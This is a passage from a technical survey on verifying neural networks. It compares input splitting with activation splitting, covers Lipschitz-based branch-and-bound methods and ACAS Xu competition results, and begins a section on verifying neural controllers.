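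With the cruder line h ≥ 0, the coefficient of x would be −1/2 and the rule would cut x immediately. The smear rule would also cut x, because the slope interval is [−1, 1] whichever lines the verifier chooses. An implementation can avoid the endless loop by giving every coefficient a small minimum size, or by occasionally cutting the longest edge instead.

A zonotope-based verifier already computes nearly the same score. In PyRAT, as Lemesle and colleagues describe it, each input starts as its midpoint plus half its width times an unknown εᵢ between −1 and 1, so the coefficient of εᵢ in the output is half the corresponding coefficient-times-width score. Relaxing an unstable neuron adds another unknown. The output's coefficients therefore also show how much of the output's width comes from the relaxations, but not which input to cut to reduce that part.

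CLIPPER, a 2026 verifier for neural controllers, ranks input cuts against other kinds of cut by the size of the gradient of the computed bound. As Akinwande and colleagues describe it, this score leaves out the width of the range being cut. It is therefore open to an objection from Paulsen and colleagues that cutting a very narrow range has little effect, even if the slope along it is steep. Akinwande and colleagues name stronger rules for choosing cuts as a natural next step.

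### Where to cut and into how many pieces

ReluVal, BaB and alpha-beta-CROWN all cut the chosen dimension at its midpoint. This is the safe choice when there is no information about where the bounds are loose, because it makes the larger piece as small as possible. Ten midpoint cuts reduce a range to less than a thousandth of its width. If every cut instead left pieces of 30% and 70%, a branch that always kept the larger piece would need 20 cuts to get below a thousandth.

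Cutting at a kink can work much better than cutting at the midpoint. For the margin 0.1 + ReLU(x) − x/2 with x between −1 and 2, ReluVal's bounds must be computed seven times with midpoint cuts but only three times with a single cut at zero. This rarely helps with several inputs, because most kinks then run at an angle to the sides of the box.

CLIPPER (Akinwande et al.) shifts each midpoint cut to the nearest grid line because it bounds the equations of the controlled system using values on a grid. If a cut fell between grid lines, the verifier would have to extend both pieces outward to the grid, and they would overlap.

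A verifier can also make several cuts at once. If it halves all five inputs of an ACAS Xu box in one step, and all 32 pieces are necessary, it needs 33 bound computations, including the one for the original box. Cutting one dimension at a time takes 63, because the verifier also bounds the intermediate boxes. But if only one half fails after each cut, cutting one dimension at a time takes 11 computations, while the single step still takes 33. Making all the cuts at once can therefore save at most about half the work, but it can also increase the work by a much larger factor.

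On a graphics processor, cutting the original box into many pieces immediately should add little time, because much of the processor would otherwise sit idle at the start of the search. Li and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes simultaneously, but ten rounds of halving produce at most 1,024. Once there are enough boxes to fill the processor, every unnecessary piece takes the place of one that the proof needs.

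## Splitting with bounds from a Lipschitz constant

The verifiers described so far compute their bounds layer by layer. A simpler kind of input splitting runs the network at single points and uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance between inputs. Once the verifier has that constant, it needs only the network's outputs at those points.

### A bound from one evaluation

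Let f be the margin, L a Lipschitz constant for it, and c the center of a box. Moving from c to another point can lower the margin by at most L times the distance. No point of the box is farther from c than a corner, so if r is the distance from the center to a corner, every x in the box satisfies

f(x) ≥ f(c) − L·r.

A box with widths w₁, …, w_d has radius r = ½√(w₁² + … + w_d²), and it passes if f(c) > L·r. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) builds a verifier on this bound. The verifier always cuts the box's longest edge, because that shortens the radius most.

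On the two-input network with the margin 5 − a − b, where both inputs run from −2 to 2, this bound can be exact. The margin at the center is 5, the radius is 2√2, and the steepest slope is √2, so the bound is 5 − √2·2√2 = 1, which is the true minimum. One run of the network is therefore enough to prove the property, while interval arithmetic gave a bound of −3 on the same box.

But the verifier first has to find L. The fastest way is to multiply the norms of the layers' weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In this network the norms are 2 and √2, which gives L = 2√2, twice the true value. The bound is then 5 − 8 = −3, no better than the one from interval arithmetic.

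### The Piyavskii-Shubert method

*Every Call is Precious* (2025) credits the use of Lipschitz constants in global optimization to two papers from 1972, by Shubert and by Piyavskii. Their method does better than the center bound when there is only one input, because it uses the values at both ends of an interval. Between a and b, the margin can't fall below a line that descends from f(a) with slope −L, or below one that descends from f(b) in the other direction. The two lines cross at

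x = (a + b)/2 + (f(a) − f(b))/(2L),

and their height there is a lower bound for the whole interval:

z = (f(a) + f(b))/2 − L·(b − a)/2.

The method repeatedly takes the interval with the lowest z and splits it in two by evaluating f at the interval's crossing point. Across all the intervals, the lines form a sawtooth.

Take the margin 0.1 + ReLU(x) − x/2 with x between −1 and 2. Its slope is never steeper than 1/2, but suppose the verifier knows only that L = 1 is valid. The margin is 0.6 at the left end and 1.1 at the right, so the first bound is 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65, at x = 0.25. The search then continues as follows:

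| New point | Margin there | Bound on both new intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.225 | −0.2125 |
| −0.1875 | 0.194 | −0.009 |
| 0.6875 | 0.444 | 0.116 |
| −0.391 | 0.295 | 0.143 |
| 0.016 | 0.108 | 0.049 |

Seven evaluations, including the two at the ends, are enough to make every remaining bound positive. Each new bound lies halfway between the old bound and the margin at the new point. Midpoint cuts with the center bound would take 11 evaluations.

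With the exact constant, L = 1/2, the values at the two endpoints already give z = 0.1 and complete the proof. Cutting at midpoints would still take seven evaluations.

If the smallest margin is μ > 0, the search ends. Each new point lies (f(a) − z)/L from the left end a of its interval and (f(b) − z)/L from the right end b. Since f is at least μ and z is at most zero in any interval that still needs splitting, neighboring points are at least μ/L apart. A range of width w therefore needs at most about L·w/μ evaluations.

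With several inputs, the lines become cones, and finding the lowest point where they meet is hard. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) note in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* that the computing time after n evaluations probably grows as n raised to a power proportional to the number of inputs.

### DeepGO and nested searches

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, avoid the cones by searching one dimension at a time. For a margin with two inputs, their tool DeepGO works with

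g(x₁) = the minimum of f(x₁, x₂) over x₂.

The minimum of g is the minimum of f, and any Lipschitz constant for f is also valid for g. DeepGO can therefore minimize g with the one-dimensional method, but every evaluation of g requires a complete search over x₂. Each additional input adds another level of nested search.

An inner search stops when it is within a chosen tolerance of its minimum, so the outer search works with slightly wrong values. Ruan and colleagues prove that if the inner error is at most ε₁ and the outer search stops within ε₂ of its minimum, the final bounds are within ε₁ + ε₂ of the true minimum. With n levels and the same tolerance ε at each, the total error is at most nε.

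The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each one-dimensional search needs 10 evaluations, two inputs need 100, five need 100,000 and eight need 100 million. An adaptive version avoids some of these evaluations by keeping all the one-dimensional searches open and continuing whichever looks most promising.

The number of neurons doesn't appear in this count, and adding neurons doesn't add levels to the search. But a larger network takes longer to run at each point, and if its Lipschitz constant is also larger, the search needs more points. Ruan and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that performance doesn't depend on network size. The method also works with sigmoid, max-pooling and softmax layers, because it only requires the network to have a Lipschitz constant.

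Ruan and colleagues tested DeepGO on six networks with two inputs, each running from 0 to 10:

| Layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 115 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 838 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 477.8 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 588.4 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

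SHERLOCK combines local search with mixed-integer programming. The times for SHERLOCK and Reluplex come from an earlier paper that used a 23-core workstation, while DeepGO ran on a laptop. DeepGO was 36 times faster than SHERLOCK on average, but almost entirely because of the last two networks. On the first four, it was 1.4 to 4.8 times faster. On ACAS Xu, DeepGO performed about as well as BaB in a comparison with published times.

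They also analyzed seven digit classifiers with 5 to 19 layers. The images had 14 × 14 pixels, and only eight hand-picked pixels could vary, each from black to white. In one case, the confidence that an image showed a zero stayed between 74.36% and 99.98%. No other digit could exceed 25.64%, so the classification was safe. When a different group of eight pixels varied on an image of a nine, one network's confidence stayed at 94.2% or more, but another network's could fall to 1.8%. None of the seven networks was safe on every image and group of pixels. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likewise identifies the number of varied inputs as DeepGO's main restriction.

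These ranges are reliable only if L is valid, and in practice DeepGO estimates it. It takes the steepest slope between neighboring evaluation points and multiplies it by a factor η greater than 1. That can miss a narrow dip. For example, the margin

0.5 − ReLU(1 − 10·|x − 0.3|)

is 0.5 at both x = 0 and x = 1 but falls to −0.5 at x = 0.3. If the search applies the rule after evaluating only the two ends, the estimated constant is zero, the lower bound is 0.5, and the false property passes.

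Ruan and colleagues' argument that the estimate exceeds the true constant applies in the limit, as the evaluation points fill the range. The search stops after finitely many points and avoids intervals where the bound is already high, so the points need not fill the range. Their paper also gives upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of individual layers, such as half the weight matrix's norm for a sigmoid layer and the full norm for tanh. Multiplying these upper bounds would give a valid constant, though probably a loose one.

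### Finding a valid constant

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) also distinguishes certified bounds from estimates. The product of layer norms is a certified bound on the Lipschitz constant, but it is typically loose. CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled slopes, gives a tighter estimate without a certificate.

LipSDP is a certified method that is usually much tighter than the product. It solves a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices, which accounts for how the layers interact and uses limits on the slope of each activation function. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, compared both with the exact constant on small ReLU networks:

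| Training data | Inputs | Product of norms | LipSDP | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value (average of 20 networks) | 1 | 3.12 | 1.62 | 1.15 |
| Abalone | 9 | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 |
| Bike sharing | 13 | 30,848 | failed | 10,802 |

LipSDP is nearly exact on two of the networks, but its solver can fail in ways that are easy to miss. On the wine network, the variant that should be most accurate returned 1.30, which is below the true Lipschitz constant. On the bike-sharing network, it returned 5,895, little more than half the true value. A verifier that used either number could accept a false property.

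*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) computes the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with another branch-and-bound search. It first computes an interval for the slope of each output with respect to each input, much as ReluVal does. The largest absolute value in each interval becomes an entry in a matrix, and the norm of that matrix is a valid Lipschitz constant. LipBaB then splits the region with the largest constant on a neuron's activation. Once a region has no unstable neurons left, its constant is exact.

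The first estimate can be very loose in deeper networks. On a network with 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 30 neurons, it was 139.8 after 0.2 seconds. LipBaB reduced this to 30.7 in 19 seconds and reached the exact value, 19.5, after 79 seconds. Every intermediate value is a valid bound, so the search can stop early. Splittgerber extended the method to other piecewise linear activations, but computing the exact constant for the bike-sharing network took almost 11 hours. For a single property, that time may be better spent bounding the margin itself by splitting on activations.

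A Lipschitz constant for a small box can be lower than one for the whole input space, because the network may be steeper outside the box, but the gain may be modest. Splittgerber computed exact constants for a network with 11 inputs and two hidden layers of 24 neurons. With every input between −1 and 1, the constant was 4.23. Narrowing each range tenfold lowered it only to 3.32, and computing that value took 5.1 seconds. The smaller radius tightens the bound far more than the smaller constant does, and taking seconds per box is too slow for a search through thousands of boxes.

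ReachLipBnB runs LipSDP once for each output direction it needs to bound, using slope limits for the activations that hold on the original box. It reuses the resulting Lipschitz constants for every piece of that box, so bounding each piece takes only one run of the network.

Entesari and colleagues tested this on a small controller with two inputs and hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, over five time steps. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 raised the number of branches from about 1,100 to 8,800, but the time rose only from 0.99 to 1.52 seconds. Computing the constants probably took most of that time. Retraining the network to have a lower Lipschitz constant reduced the number of branches to between 200 and 2,900. Bounding four smaller pieces of each box and using the lowest result cut the number of branches by 40% to 55% but increased the total time.

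Newer methods need less computation to find local constants. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) applies linear relaxation to the calculation of the network's slope and, when time allows, tightens the result by splitting on neurons. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) works through the network one layer at a time and uses the input region to narrow each neuron's slope limits. Its computation grows linearly with depth.

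Designers can also build the constant into the network. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses layers that keep the network's slope below a chosen limit whatever its weights, so L is known before training starts. Nobody has to estimate L, but the limit restricts which functions the network can learn.

### Extension to control loops

A controller's output affects the system's next state, which becomes the controller's next input. For linear systems, ReachLipBnB analyzes this loop one step at a time. It encloses the possible states after each step in a rotated box, oriented using simulated trajectories, and starts the next search from that box. Working one step at a time keeps the Lipschitz constants manageable, but each box includes some states that the system can't reach, and these errors can accumulate.

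Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, instead treat the whole trajectory as one function of the starting state. They prove that this function has a Lipschitz constant. Over one control step of length t, it is at most

(L_u·L_n·t + 1)·e^(L_x·t),

where L_n is the controller's constant, and L_u and L_x limit how strongly the control signal and the state affect the system's rate of change. Constants for successive steps multiply. With L_n = 5, L_u = L_x = 1 and steps of 0.1 seconds, the factor is about 1.66 per step, which grows to nearly 25,000 after two seconds.

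Their tool, DeepNNC, doesn't use this formula in its searches. Like DeepGO, it estimates constants from sampled slopes, and its soundness proof assumes those estimates are high enough. DeepNNC took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds on six benchmarks, while one rival, ReachNN*, took from 5 seconds to almost four hours. The rival tools bound their approximation errors, so part of DeepNNC's speed comes from giving a weaker guarantee.

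*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) certifies functions that mark out a system's safe states. One option it describes for estimating the closed loop's Lipschitz constant is to compare pairs of sampled states, but this raises the same concern because it gives only a lower bound on the constant. The number of samples needed for certification also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

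### How many evaluations any method needs

Suppose a verifier has only L and the margin's values at the points it has evaluated, and all those values are μ. Another function with Lipschitz constant L could match these values and still fall to zero at a point that is μ/L away from the nearest evaluated point. To rule this out, the verifier must evaluate the margin within μ/L of every point in the box.

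If distance means the largest change in any one input, each evaluation covers a cube with sides of 2μ/L. A box with d inputs, each of width w, then needs at least

(L·w/(2μ))^d

evaluations. With L = 10, w = 1 and μ = 0.1, that is 50 for one input, 2,500 for two and over 312 million for five. No choice of points avoids this, however cleverly the method uses earlier results.

Finding a minimum is often much easier than proving that it is one. For a constant function, Bachoc and colleagues point out, the first point tried is already a minimum, but certifying this to within ε takes about (L/ε)^d evaluations. Functions that rise well above their minimum over most of the box need fewer, because the verifier can space its points more widely where the margin is large. Bachoc and colleagues prove that the number required to certify a minimum to within ε is roughly proportional to

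∫ dx / (f(x) − min f + ε)^d,

taken over the whole box. A simple method that repeatedly cuts the box with the lowest center bound achieves this up to a logarithmic factor. More elaborate ways to pick points can therefore improve little on bisection when L is larger than the true constant.

The result weakens as L approaches the true constant, because less slope is then left for the hidden dip. Bachoc and colleagues show that, in two or more dimensions, the Piyavskii-Shubert method needs only two evaluations for a cone whose slope is exactly L. The two-input network above, proved with one evaluation, is a similar case.

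The argument doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the weights. It depends on a second function that agrees with the first at every evaluated point, but a given set of weights defines only one function. For example, if the weights into the output are all zero, the verifier can show with one pass of interval arithmetic that the margin is constant, however many inputs there are. Verifying ReLU networks is still NP-complete, but the difficulty is in computing with the weights, not in missing information.

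### Compared with bound propagation

A Lipschitz verifier can check any system it can run, including a simulator or a network with unusual layers, if it has a valid constant. Each box requires one ordinary run of the network, which graphics processors do quickly in batches. Bound propagation needs a rule for every kind of layer and does more work per box.

The advantage of symbolic bounds is that they equal the true minimum once a box is small enough that every neuron is stable. A bound with a fixed L still uses the steepest slope found anywhere in the original box. On the quarter of the two-input network where both inputs run from 0 to 2, interval arithmetic gives the true minimum of 1, but with L = 2√2 the center bound is 3 − 4 = −1. Further cuts shrink the center bound's error only in proportion to the width of the box.

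The radius also loosens the bound. If all d inputs have the same width, a corner is √d times as far from the center as the nearest face. For a margin that depends on only one of 784 inputs, the center bound allows for a drop 28 times as large as the margin's largest possible drop. Measuring distance by the largest change in any input, with a Lipschitz constant for that distance, removes this error.

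Slope information can speed up convergence on smooth networks. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) adds the slope at the center and a limit on curvature to the Lipschitz bound. *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020) gets second-order convergence using only the value at the center, if the slope has a known Lipschitz constant. Neither improvement applies to ReLU networks, because they have kinks.

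The only direct timing comparison is on Entesari and colleagues' two-input controller. Reach-LP, which combines bound propagation with input splitting, took 0.89 seconds, slightly less than ReachLipBnB at its loosest tolerance. The two tools enclose the reachable states in different shapes, so the times alone don't show which is better.

Some recent verifiers use Lipschitz searches only for the parts of a problem that have few dimensions. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) applies Lipschitz branch and bound to the few geometric parameters that alter an image. This gives piecewise linear bounds on each pixel's value, which are passed to an ordinary verifier. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) applies Piyavskii's method to single neurons, whose activation functions have only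 one input, to find linear relaxations for bound propagation. With one global Lipschitz constant per function instead of local constants, the method verified only one fewer instance on a benchmark of digit classifiers.

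## Evidence from networks with few inputs

Verifiers that split the input have done very well on the five-input ACAS Xu networks. But most published results compare whole verifiers, which differ in their bounds, solvers and hardware as well as in how they split. In the few experiments that change only the type of split, input splitting accounts for much less of this success.

### ReluVal against Reluplex

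In 2018, Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex, which cuts on neurons, using the ten standard ACAS Xu properties. The times below are totals over all the networks tested on each property:

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 443,561 s | 14,603 s | over 30 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 s | 117,243 s | 1 |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040 s | 19,019 s | 2 |
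| 4 | 42 | 13,920 s | 442 s | 32 |
| 5 | 1 | 23,213 s | 217 s | 107 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 s | 47 s | 4,729 |
| 7 | 1 | over 86,400 s | 9,240 s | over 9 |
| 8 | 1 | 43,200 s | 40 s | 1,069 |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 s | 15,640 s | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 23,683 s | 11 s | 2,165 |

Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, but hardly any of the individual speedups are close to 200. On five properties they added to the ten standard ones, the speedup ranged from 36 to 24,580. But over the ten standard properties, ReluVal took about 49 hours in total and Reluplex at least 313, a ratio of just over 6. Property 2 accounts for two-thirds of ReluVal's total.

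Every property in the table varies at most five inputs, so the number of inputs can't explain why the speedup is 1 on one property and 4,729 on another.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of splitting on inputs. ReluVal carries symbolic expressions through the network, while Reluplex bounds each unstable neuron from above only by a constant. The symbolic expressions alone made ReluVal about 10,000 times faster than it was with plain intervals. If that held for every property, ReluVal with plain intervals would have been slower than Reluplex on all ten. ReluVal also checked input boxes in parallel on a 16-core server, and solvers such as Reluplex are hard to parallelize.

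### The same bounds with different cuts

Bunel and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment in 2020. They gave each verifier one processor core and up to two hours for each of 188 ACAS Xu properties. Reluplex solved 79.26% of the properties within two hours. BaBSB, which tries splitting each input before choosing which one to split, solved 98.40% within one hour. It solved as many properties as Reluplex in about a hundredth of the time.

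Two other verifiers in the study, BaB and reluBaB, performed almost equally well on ACAS Xu, which suggests that the result above is not a clear win for input splitting. BaB always splits the widest input, while reluBaB always splits on the first unstable neuron in the earliest layer that has one. Both choose their splits crudely, and both solve linear programs to recompute the bounds on every neuron after each split, so the main difference between them is the kind of split.

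Bunel and colleagues credit the large gains to careful choice of input dimension and to rebuilt bounds, and say that whether a method splits on inputs or on neurons contributed little. BaBSB did much better than BaB only because it chose its input dimensions more carefully. Both reluBaB and Planet, an earlier verifier by Ehlers, split on neurons and use the same triangle relaxation, but reluBaB did much better. It rebuilds the relaxation for every subproblem, whereas Planet builds it once.

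The study includes BaBSR, a verifier that carefully chooses which neurons to split, but does not test it on ACAS Xu because it uses looser bounds. Both crude and careful input splitting are therefore compared only with crude activation splitting. The results can't show whether careful input splitting beats careful activation splitting when both use tight bounds.

Tight bounds are also expensive. On a sample of 20 ACAS Xu properties, the average time per subproblem was:

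| Verifier | Cut | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|
| BaB | Input | 2.11 s |
| BaBSB | Input | 1.81 s |
| reluBaB | Neuron | 1.69 s |
| Reluplex | Neuron | 0.30 s |
| Planet | Neuron | 0.0015 s |

Planet can examine more than a thousand subproblems in the time BaB takes for one, but it still performs worse on ACAS Xu because it needs so many more. Some of the differences in speed come from the software, since Planet and Reluplex use a free linear programming solver and the three BaB programs use Gurobi, a commercial one that is probably faster.

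The ranking changes on a smaller network. CollisionDetection is a set of 500 properties of a shallow network with six inputs, which predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Most verifiers solved all of them in about 10 seconds, and Planet and Reluplex were extremely fast. Only reluBaB was much slower. BaB computes its bounds the same way as reluBaB, so this result favors input splitting over crude activation splitting. But Planet also splits on activations and was among the fastest, so activation splitting works well here if each subproblem takes little compute.

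Some of the CollisionDetection properties have tiny margins, because Ehlers generated them by searching for the largest region in which the network's prediction stays the same. BaB handled these properties, even though small margins should be hard for input splitting. The network has only two small hidden layers, which probably keeps the bounds fairly tight. Tight bounds are harder to get in deeper networks, and Bunel and colleagues found that rebuilding the relaxation helped much more on a deep ACAS Xu network than on this one.

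### Networks with correlated neurons

TwinStream, a set of 81 artificial networks, is the clearest case where input splitting does badly even though the networks have few inputs. Bunel and colleagues built them with 5, 10 or 25 inputs, two to five layers and at most 25 neurons per layer. Neurons in the same layer are highly correlated, meaning they combine the previous layer's values with similar weights. All the properties to be verified are true.

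BaB and BaBSB performed worst. MIPplanet performed best. It gives Gurobi the whole problem, with a binary variable for each unstable ReLU. When Gurobi branches on one of these variables, it is splitting on activations, because each branch fixes that neuron as active or inactive.

A small example shows why correlation can matter more than the number of inputs. Let z be the sum of five inputs, each between −1 and 1, and take the margin

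0.09 + ReLU(z) − ReLU(z),

which is always 0.09. On a box where z runs from l to u, with l < 0 < u, the triangle relaxation gives the lower bound

0.09 + ul/(u − l).

The second term is negative, and it shrinks only as the box does. If the verifier halves every input four times, it gets 16^5 boxes, or about a million. The surface z = 0 runs through the interior of 156,480 of them, and the bound is still negative on every one, so the search has to examine at least that many. Splitting on an activation needs only two cases, provided the bounds use the condition on z, because fixing one neuron also fixes the other.

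Verifiers that split on activations had mixed results on TwinStream. reluBaB spent too long on each subproblem. BaBSR estimates the benefit of each split by assuming that the other neurons stay as they were, which is badly wrong when fixing one neuron changes many others. A variant that recomputes one layer's bounds with linear programs did better than both.

Bunel and colleagues conclude that activation splitting is preferable when layers are highly correlated, even in small networks. MIPplanet's lead is weak evidence for this, since Gurobi has many other ways to speed up a search. Better evidence is that reluBaB performed better than BaB, since both use the same bounds.

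### Varying one feature at a time

Bunel and colleagues also trained a set of 27 networks, PCAMNIST, to separate the effects of size and margin. The base network has 10 inputs, four layers of 25 neurons and a true property with a margin of 1,000. Each of the other networks differs from the base in one of these features.

For almost every method, the problem became harder with more inputs, wider layers or a margin closer to zero. The sign of a small margin made little difference.

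A large margin lets the verifier discard subproblems earlier, whether it splits on inputs or activations. A small margin is therefore a reason to expect a long search, but not by itself a reason to switch from one kind of split to the other. The sample is small, and Bunel and colleagues warn against generalizing from it.

### ACAS Xu in 2026

These early times are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2026 competition, each verifier had 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu instances, of which 139 were true and 47 false. Ladner and colleagues report that three verifiers solved all of them. The table shows these three and four others whose methods differ in useful ways:

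| Verifier | Cuts | Proofs (of 139) | Counterexamples (of 47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | Inputs or neurons | 139 | 47 |
| PyRAT | Inputs on small networks, neurons on large ones | 139 | 47 |
| Vibecheck | Not stated | 139 | 47 |
| CORA | Inputs and neurons together | 137 | 47 |
| nnenum | Neurons | 139 | 44 |
| Agate | Inputs | 85 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | None | 54 | 38 |

Vibecheck is a newcomer that a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues do not say whether alpha-beta-CROWN split on inputs or activations for ACAS Xu. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that alpha-beta-CROWN's developers had added Clip-and-Verify, a technique that tightens the bounds after either kind of split. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex,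 and DPNeurifyFV, which refines ReluVal's symbolic intervals, did not take part in the 2026 competition, so neither has times from it.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that searches for counterexamples, computes linear bounds over the whole input box, and stops if the bounds are too loose. It still proved 54 of the 139 true instances, so more than a third of them need no splitting and can't be used to compare input splitting with activation splitting.

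Agate, an early version of a new verifier, combines input splitting with plain interval arithmetic, which gives crude bounds. Even on networks with five inputs and with a modern graphics processor, it proved only 85 instances, more than SuperSimple but far fewer than the leading verifiers. Its developer attributes the missing counterexamples to a late bug, but that bug doesn't explain the missing proofs.

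The most informative result comes from nnenum, which passes sets of values through the network and splits a set in two where a neuron could be either active or inactive. It proved all 139 true instances, as many as PyRAT, so input splitting is not necessary for ACAS Xu, even with a two-minute limit.

PyRAT and nnenum are fast on different properties. Ladner and colleagues number the instances without naming the properties, but the results fit the usual order, in which the 45 instances of property 1 come first. On property 1, PyRAT typically took about 1.5 seconds and never more than 2.8, while nnenum typically took 5 seconds and once took 77.5. On the instances where properties 3 and 4 hold, nnenum typically took 0.2 seconds and PyRAT 1.1.

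The size of the input box probably explains much of this. Property 1 leaves both angles unrestricted, so many neurons can change state. Properties 3 and 4 cover only intruders nearly dead ahead, so fewer neurons can change state and nnenum has fewer cases to check. But the times aren't directly comparable, because PyRAT had a graphics processor and nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processor cores. Differences of less than a second also mean little, because the organizers subtract start-up times from the results, and they measured these at 0.9 seconds for nnenum and 7.5 for PyRAT.

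Verifiers have become much faster since 2018, whether they split on inputs or on activations. Reluplex had not finished property 1 after five days, while ReluVal took four hours. PyRAT now proves it on all 45 networks in a little over a minute. Property 7 took ReluVal more than two and a half hours, but in 2026 alpha-beta-CROWN found a counterexample to it in 0.37 seconds. Faster hardware accounts for part of the gain.

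Three verifiers have perfect scores on the standard ACAS Xu benchmark, so it no longer separates the best ones. Isomorphic ACAS Xu, a variant new in 2026, still separates them. Only alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 50 of its instances, while PyRAT solved 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32.

### Other benchmarks with two to six inputs

The 2026 competition included several other benchmarks with few inputs. In the table below, the number of true instances is the number that alpha-beta-CROWN proved, which no other verifier with a sound method exceeded:

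| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | True instances | PyRAT | nnenum | Agate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 20 | 20 | 3 | 6 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 203,000 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 0 |
| cGAN | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| cersyve | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 275 | 68 | 0 | not entered | 0 |

TLL Verify Bench provides the best evidence for input splitting. Its networks have only two inputs but can be very large. Agate proved twice as many instances as nnenum on this benchmark, despite its crude bounds, whereas nnenum was far ahead on ACAS Xu. This fits the idea that input splitting suits large networks with few inputs. However, Agate's lead on TLL Verify Bench is only three instances, and the programs ran on different hardware.

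Nine verifiers, including nnenum and PyRAT, solved every instance of LinearizeNN, a benchmark about a controller for taxiing aircraft. SuperSimple proved only 14 of the 59 instances whose property holds, so most of those are not trivial. Agate scored zero, which is hard to interpret because Agate is unfinished and may lack a feature that the benchmark needs.

The cGAN networks have as many inputs as ACAS Xu but are much larger. Each one generates an image from five numbers and then estimates the distance to a vehicle in that image. A verifier has only five input dimensions to split, but it must compute bounds through the whole image generator, so each subproblem takes far more computation. The organizers allowed about 17 minutes per instance instead of two, and even the best verifiers left one of the 21 unsolved. nnenum's failure is weak evidence about splitting on activations, because nnenum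 is designed for ReLU networks and some of the cGAN networks are vision transformers, which also use other operations.

LSNC-ReLU is the strongest evidence against judging a problem by its number of inputs. Its network is the smallest in the table, with six inputs and 275 parameters. alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, but PyRAT proved none of the 68 in which the property holds. The time limit was short, at about 27 seconds per instance, and the properties are unusual. They concern the stability of a controlled drone, and each applies only inside a ring-shaped region of the drone's states. A box that crosses the edge of the ring contains inputs to which the property doesn't apply, and the verifier has to exclude them before it can get a useful bound.

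Another benchmark, Relusplitter, makes a problem harder without changing its inputs, its margin or the function the network computes. It takes existing networks, including some from ACAS Xu, and rewrites them so that stable neurons become unstable. This loosens the bounds, so a verifier that splits the input may need more boxes for the same proof. alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, which include image classifiers as well as ACAS Xu networks. PyRAT, which had a perfect score on the standard ACAS Xu benchmark, solved 94.

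## Neural controllers and closed-loop systems

A neural controller reads the state of a physical system, such as a drone's position, tilt and speed, and chooses an action, which changes the state it reads next. To prove that this loop is stable or safe, a verifier must bound the system's dynamics as well as the network's output. Verifiers usually refine those bounds by splitting the input, which here is the state.

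### Why verifiers split the state

The systems in this section have between 2 and 12 state variables, and their networks are often small. Their properties usually must hold over a wide region of states. All three traits favor splitting the state space.

The physics is another reason. A car's sideways position, for example, changes at a rate equal to its speed times the sine of its heading. Neither multiplication nor sine has an active and an inactive state, so no single cut makes either of them linear. Smaller boxes do tighten their relaxations quickly. If x is at least l₁ and y is at least l₂, one valid lower bound on their product is

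xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂.

This bound is off by exactly (x − l₁)(y − l₂), which is at most the product of the box's two widths. Halving one width halves that maximum, and halving both cuts it to a quarter. The gap between a sine curve and the best straight lines around it also falls to about a quarter when its range is halved. Splitting the state range tightens the bounds on both the physics and the network, whereas fixing one neuron may leave the bounds on the physics almost as loose as before.

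### A stability condition as one inequality

To prove that a controller brings a system to rest at a target state, called the equilibrium, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V. It resembles an energy: it is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If g(x) is the state that follows x under the controller, the decrease condition is

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x),

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Each step then removes at least a fraction κ of the remaining energy, so V shrinks toward zero and the state approaches the equilibrium.

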